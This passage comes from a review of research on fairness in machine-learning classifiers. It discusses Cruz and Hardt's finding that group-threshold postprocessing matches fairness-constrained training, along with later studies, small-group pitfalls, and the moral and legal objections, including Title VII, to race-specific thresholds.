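Cruz and Hardt also tested how unprocessing changed fairness-constrained models trained on ACSIncome with exponentiated gradient and FairGBM. On a plot of accuracy against fairness violation, these models at first barely overlapped with ordinary ones, which were more accurate and had more disparity. After unprocessing, the constrained models shifted toward the ordinary ones, and the two groups clearly overlapped.

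That alone does not prove that the scores are equally good under a fairness constraint, as Woodworth and colleagues showed with a population they constructed. The reverse test addresses this problem. When Cruz and Hardt postprocessed the ordinary gradient boosting models, these reached the low disparities that only the constrained models had reached before. On this dataset, the ordinary scores evidently captured the within-group differences needed for equalized odds.

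Cruz and Hardt concluded that the scores from constrained and unconstrained training are interchangeable, so a developer can train one good model and decide later how much disparity to allow. Postprocessing also gave better control over the result, because the models trained under a constraint varied widely in how well they satisfied it.

Learned fair representations was an exception. Its models had less disparity than ordinary models on ACSIncome but were still less accurate after unprocessing. One would expect this from a method that discards information before training begins.

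### Whether models keep their ranking

Cruz and Hardt also tested directly whether the ranking by unprocessed accuracy holds at smaller values of r. They used four pairs of models for ACSIncome:

- gradient boosting against gradient boosting with exponentiated gradient
- gradient boosting against a random forest with exponentiated gradient
- gradient boosting against a neural network with the correlation remover
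- a random forest against a neural network with the correlation remover

In each pair, the first model was the most accurate of its type, and the second had the best weighted average of accuracy and fairness for its type. As trained, neither model was both more accurate and fairer than the other. Cruz and Hardt then unprocessed both models and postprocessed them across the whole range of r. In all four pairs, the model with the higher unprocessed accuracy had the better tradeoff between accuracy and fairness throughout that range.

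This check is limited because it covers only four pairs from one dataset, and all eight models were among the best of their type. Cruz and Hardt expect the ranking to hold for models close to the Bayes optimal score, but they accept that it fails in constructed examples. The result gives little guidance about weak models.

The main experiment compared the postprocessed scores of m\* with the other models as trained, so it is not a full check either. Another model might have given an even better frontier after postprocessing. Accuracy would then be an imperfect guide to which scores to postprocess, but the case for group thresholds over the other fairness methods would be stronger.

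### Two groups and the medical survey

With only White and Black respondents, there was less disparity to remove. The violation of m\* on ACSIncome was 0.16, compared with 0.38 for four groups. Cruz and Hardt ran this version because many fairness papers consider only two groups, and because methods that train under a constraint should be most likely to disprove the hypothesis on this easier problem.

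Two of the tasks, ACSMobility and ACSEmployment, were too easy to be informative. On both, m\* had a violation below 0.01 with no fairness constraint, so the methods had almost no disparity to reduce and were almost certain to tie. Cruz and Hardt advise against using these two tasks with two groups as fairness benchmarks. That leaves nine scenarios with a real disparity.

MEPS is the only dataset from outside the census survey, so it provides the best evidence on whether the result carries over to other data. The task is to predict whether a person will use medical services, such as office visits and hospital stays, at least ten times in a year. The three groups are Hispanic, non-Hispanic White and non-White. Cruz and Hardt trained and validated the models on 33,400 people from two survey panels and tested them on 15,675 people from a later one, which is a more realistic test than a random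 split.

On MEPS, m\* was 85.9% accurate, and its postprocessed scores again matched or dominated the other models. But the confidence intervals were the widest in the study, so a rival method could have a modest advantage that the experiment did not detect. There was also little accuracy to lose, because giving everyone the same answer satisfies equalized odds perfectly and is only about three percentage points less accurate than m\*.

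Cruz and Hardt attribute the wide intervals mainly to the small dataset, which is less than a tenth the size of the one for the smallest census task. They add that a model trained on so little data may produce scores further from the Bayes optimum, where the theoretical guarantees for postprocessing are weaker. They call for more research on when postprocessing stops being optimal in practice.

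## Responses to the study and limits of its result

### Decisions and scores

Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, accept the study's finding and test its software, error-parity, against four preprocessing and five inprocessing methods. All ten methods work with neural networks. They argue that the best method depends on how the task defines the groups, which fairness criterion applies, and whether the system produces decisions or scores.

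On ACSPublicCoverage, the unadjusted network made correct decisions for 78.8% of people. Defrance and colleagues then required demographic parity by sex, age and race, each taken separately, so that no group's rate of positive decisions could differ from the overall rate by more than a tenth. Only two of the ten methods met this limit: error-parity, with 77.5% accuracy, and exponentiated gradient, with 49.6%. Exponentiated gradient was a weak comparison, since it reached only 72.3% even under the loosest limits.

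Error-parity did much worse when the output was a score. The measure for scores was AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen actual positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting as half. Random scores get 50% and a perfect ranking gets 100%. The unadjusted network had an AUROC of 81.2%, while error-parity's results were between 68% and 70%.

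This drop comes mostly from the form of the output. A yes-or-no decision removes all differences between people on the same side of the threshold, so it gives a single point on the ROC plot. The area under the lines from that point to the two corners is (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2. The AUROC fell even at limits that the unadjusted network already met or nearly met, and exponentiated gradient, which also produces decisions, never exceeded 71.1%. Defrance and colleagues give the same explanation and note that error-parity performs very well on the decisions it was designed for.

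The result matters to an organization that needs scores, for example because a caseworker reads them before deciding. One inprocessing method in the test, which penalizes disparities in the scores themselves, kept the full 81.2% at every limit. Xian and Zhao describe a related problem. If a lender changes its acceptance rate after deployment, a postprocessed classifier may no longer be fair, and the lender has to repeat the optimization. Repeating it takes seconds, but doesn't help someone who wants one score that stays fair at every threshold.

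### Accuracy on biased labels

Cruz and Hardt measured accuracy against the recorded outcomes. If those outcomes are biased, the most accurate classifier may be the one that best reproduces the bias.

Defrance and colleagues tested this on 856 pupils with two sets of labels. One set is people's guesses about how each pupil would do at school, and the other is how the pupil actually did. They trained the models on the guesses, which they assume to be far more biased, and evaluated them on both sets. Lower disparity came with lower accuracy on the guesses, as usual, but with higher accuracy on the actual results. The methods with the better tradeoff on the guesses did worse on the actual results.

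Biased labels also affect equalized odds, because the true and false positive rates depend on who is labeled positive. A classifier can satisfy the criterion on the recorded labels but violate it on the correct ones.

The test is small and covers an extreme case, in which the training labels are other people's opinions. Defrance and colleagues see no such label bias in the census data that Cruz and Hardt used for 10 of their 11 scenarios. The objection therefore applies less to the study's measurements than to their use in other settings such as hiring, where the label may be a manager's rating.

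Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, draw a stronger conclusion. They imagine a world in which the protected attribute has no causal effect on the outcome. In that world, all groups have the same outcome rate, several fairness criteria that normally conflict hold at the same time, and fairness does not reduce accuracy. To approximate this world, they change the data before training. In a credit example, they estimate what an applicant's debt and loan amount would have been without the effect of group membership. The approach worked in simulations and on US mortgage data.

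Preprocessing did worst among the fairness methods in Cruz and Hardt's experiments, but Leininger and colleagues think recorded outcomes, which Cruz and Hardt used to judge it, are the wrong standard. Leininger and colleagues would instead use outcomes in an imaginary world, which requires a causal model of the data and a moral judgment that differences between groups come entirely from discrimination or biased data collection. Nobody can check a classifier against those imaginary outcomes, so on real data the case for this kind of preprocessing depends on these assumptions.

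### When the group is unknown

Group thresholds require the decision maker to know each person's group. Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), in *FRAPPÉ*, point out that this is often impractical, since a lender would have to ask for an applicant's ethnicity before predicting their credit score. They cite the study on the computing cost of inprocessing and propose a form of postprocessing that needs no group at decision time. It adds a correction to the original score:

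new score = old score + T(x),

where x stands for the person's features and T is a small model. Training chooses T to minimize

average change in the model's outputs + λ × unfairness penalty.

A larger λ reduces disparity more and changes the outputs more. The penalty can come from any inprocessing method that uses one. It requires group labels only during training.

Ţifrea and colleagues proved that, for a family of models that includes linear and logistic regression, this objective can match the inprocessing objective up to a constant, so the two approaches have the same solutions. They have no such proof for neural networks, but in their experiments a linear correction to a three-layer network matched the tradeoffs of inprocessing. It was also faster, taking 11.7 minutes to trace the tradeoff on UCI Adult, including training the base model, compared with 85.4 minutes for the inprocessing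 method with the same penalty.

The correction did better than inprocessing when only a small part of the training data had group labels. With so few labels, a network trained with the penalty overfits the labeled people, and stopping the training early to prevent this can leave it a poor predictor. In the hardest test, inprocessing struggled to beat a baseline that gives the favorable outcome to people at random. The correction avoided the problem because the base model had already learned to predict from all the data.

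These results support Cruz and Hardt's view that a developer can train a model first and deal with disparity later. They are weaker evidence for thresholds in particular, because T is a second trained model with access to every feature.

Xian and Zhao's method is closer to thresholding. They cite the study as evidence that ordinary models produce scores good enough to postprocess. When the group is unknown, their method predicts it and averages the group thresholds according to the predicted probabilities. Suppose demographic parity calls for a threshold of 0.6 in one group and 0.4 in the other. A person with a 75% chance of belonging to the first group gets a threshold of 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.55. Equalized odds also depends on the true outcome, so for that criterion the method predicts group and outcome jointly. The classifier is fair even when individual predictions are inaccurate,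 as long as the predicted probabilities are right on average among people with the same predictions.

Xian and Zhao compared this method with exponentiated gradient and with adversarial training, which penalizes a network if a second network can detect the group from its internal features. The inprocessing methods could reach higher accuracy, but in most cases postprocessing reached lower disparities than they could. This is a partial exception to Cruz and Hardt's result, in a setting where their group thresholds cannot be used. The data split also favored inprocessing. On UCI Adult and COMPAS, the inprocessing models trained on 70% of the data and the base models for postprocessing on 35%. In a separate test, giving the base model the group as an input generally raised its accuracy, and in most cases postprocessing then reached lower disparities.

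### Small groups and tuning

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (September 2026) does not cite the study, but it gives reasons for caution about group thresholds. It covers eight evaluations from seven data sources and uses Fairlearn's strict thresholds. Its main measure is the gap in positive prediction rates between the groups with the highest and lowest rates. Thresholds for demographic parity narrowed this gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it began above 0.2, and widened it in 3 of the 4 where it began below 0.05.

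That would be a poor record for a method meant to remove large disparities. But all five failures among the 14 cases reversed after one of two changes:

| Data and model | Original gap, before → after thresholds | Change | New gap, before → after thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.545 → 0.714 | Ignore groups under 30 | 0.385 → 0.187 |
| COMPAS, random forest | 0.568 → 0.714 | Ignore groups under 30 | 0.202 → 0.163 |
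| Census income, logistic regression | 0.301 → 0.348 | Ignore groups under 30 | 0.301 → 0.114 |
| Census income, gradient boosting | 0.302 → 0.373 | Ignore groups under 30 | 0.302 → 0.078 |
| Student grades, random forest | 0.235 → 0.363 | Fit thresholds on held-out data | 0.235 → 0.007 |

A tiny group can determine the whole gap. The COMPAS test data had 1,235 people, including seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and removing those eight reversed the finding. The last failure instead occurred because the random forest was 100% accurate on its own training data, so thresholds fitted there worked badly on new students.

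Cruz and Hardt chose their thresholds on separate validation data and had large groups, so neither problem undermines their result. But the result is little help when a group has only eight people. Leaving a small group out of the measurement makes it more reliable, but provides no assurance about how the classifier treats that group's members.

The three failures below 0.05 were small in absolute terms. The largest was in agricultural lending, where the gap rose from 0.009 to 0.031. A developer willing to accept a gap of 0.05 would have had no reason to intervene.

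A more troubling case involved consumer loans from Lending Club, where the original gradient boosting model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. The thresholds brought this ratio close to 1 by raising the share of borrowers predicted to default from less than 4% to about 40% in each of the four groups. The actual default rate was 20%.

Part of this change may come from choosing thresholds to maximize balanced accuracy rather than from the fairness constraint. Balanced accuracy gives actual positives and actual negatives equal weight, however rare one of them is, so maximizing it encourages more predictions of a rare outcome. The original model used the standard threshold. As the paper acknowledges, separating the two effects would require thresholds that maximize balanced accuracy without a fairness constraint. Unprocessing would provide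 these thresholds if the losses were set to match balanced accuracy.

Tuning can also distort comparisons. Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Different Horses for Different Courses*, tested seven inprocessing methods on seven tabular datasets, with seven combinations of batch size, learning rate and network design. In an earlier benchmark that used a single combination, one method had performed best. When Ganesh and colleagues compared the best models from each method, several methods were competitive on almost every dataset. They neither cite the study nor test postprocessing, so their result cannot show whether it would perform as well. But the result fits Cruz and Hardt's argument that the quality of the underlying model explains much of a method's apparent advantage.

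Ganesh and colleagues suggest choosing between similar methods on other grounds, such as how arbitrary the predictions are. On ACSIncome, 26% of people received different predictions from different ordinary models of similar accuracy. For the seven fairness methods, the figure ranged from 32% to 75%. Group thresholds can add arbitrariness when they rely on coin flips.

### Moral and legal objections

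Cruz and Hardt take no position on whether error rates should be equal. One objection to equalizing them is that it usually means using different standards for different groups. If a lender's scores are accurate and its thresholds differ by group, it will refuse some applicants who are more likely to repay than others it approves.

Equal error rates also conflict with other kinds of equality. Suppose that 50% of one group and 20% of another would repay a loan, and that both groups have a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2. Then 80% of approved applicants in the first group would repay, compared with 50% in the second. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, concludes from such conflicts that practitioners must choose between ethical tradeoffs according to the context. Ţifrea and colleagues also consider it an open question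 whether equalized odds is a suitable measure of inequity.

Postprocessing can target several fairness criteria at once, not just equalized odds. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) use the hulls of the groups' ROC curves to satisfy such a combination approximately. One criterion limits the gap between groups in the share of approved applicants who repay. This share is a ratio, so constraining it makes the optimization nonlinear. Jiang and Dobriban make the problem linear again by fixing a central value for the share, and they repeat the calculation for many values. On COMPAS and ACSIncome, their classifiers kept the gaps in approval rates, error rates and this share small at the same time, with little avoidable loss of accuracy. The user still has to decide how large a gap to allow in each measure.

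Another objection is that strict equality can make predictions worse for the better-served group without helping anyone, as in the earlier two-group example. Xian and Zhao's formula for equalized odds does this by adding random noise to the scores, with more noise for the group whose outcomes the model predicts better. But this objection is mainly to the criterion, and it applies to any method that enforces strict equalized odds.

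One objection to using Cruz and Hardt's method for hiring is legal. They set thresholds by race in all 11 scenarios, but Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act, as Congress amended it in 1991, forbids employers to use "different cutoff scores" on employment-related tests because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. A model that scores job applicants would probably count as such a test, so an American employer could not safely copy the method.

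Employers are also under pressure to reduce disparities. Under the four-fifths rule, a US employment guideline, a group's selection rate counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the most favored group's rate. An employer may therefore need to reduce a disparity without using the most direct method.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination by race or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction. It has no clause about thresholds, but a lender that set a separate one for each race would have to explain why this isn't discrimination.

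Methods that do not use group membership at decision time avoid explicitly treating groups differently, but the objection to doing so may still apply to them. Ţifrea and colleagues found that their correction was correlated with the protected attribute and with features such as marital status. Under Ferrara's definition of equal treatment, a model's logic must not depend on group membership directly or through such proxies. A correction of this kind would have difficulty meeting that standard.

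### Images, text and uptake

Cruz and Hardt tested only tabular data. Xian and Zhao's experiments include a text task, identifying a person's occupation from a short biography. The dataset has 393,423 biographies and 28 occupations, with gender as the protected attribute. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, and compared postprocessing with adversarial training, the only one of their inprocessing methods that can handle more than two classes. Across their tasks with many classes, inprocessing generally did not reach disparities as low as postprocessing did. This is encouraging for postprocessing, but the comparison covers only one inprocessing method, and the classifier was not given the person's gender.

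Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) include a task with photographs of faces in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, but do not cite Cruz and Hardt's study. They developed inprocessing and postprocessing versions of the same method and proved that both approach the best possible tradeoff as the data grow and the estimation errors shrink. In the main experiments, they compared each version only with methods of its own type, so the results on photographs do not test Cruz and Hardt's claim. On two tabular datasets, they also used both versions in sequence, and the results generally fell between those of the two versions alone. Both this paper and Xian and Zhao's concern classifiers, not models that generate text.

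The older view that inprocessing works best persists. In a doctoral thesis from Graz University of Technology dated June 2026, Ferrara writes that inprocessing methods "typically achieve the most optimal mathematical trade-off" between usefulness and fairness. Ferrara cites no evidence for this at that point, but explains that these methods optimize for accuracy and fairness together during training. Cruz and Hardt looked for an advantage of this kind in 11 scenarios and did not find one.
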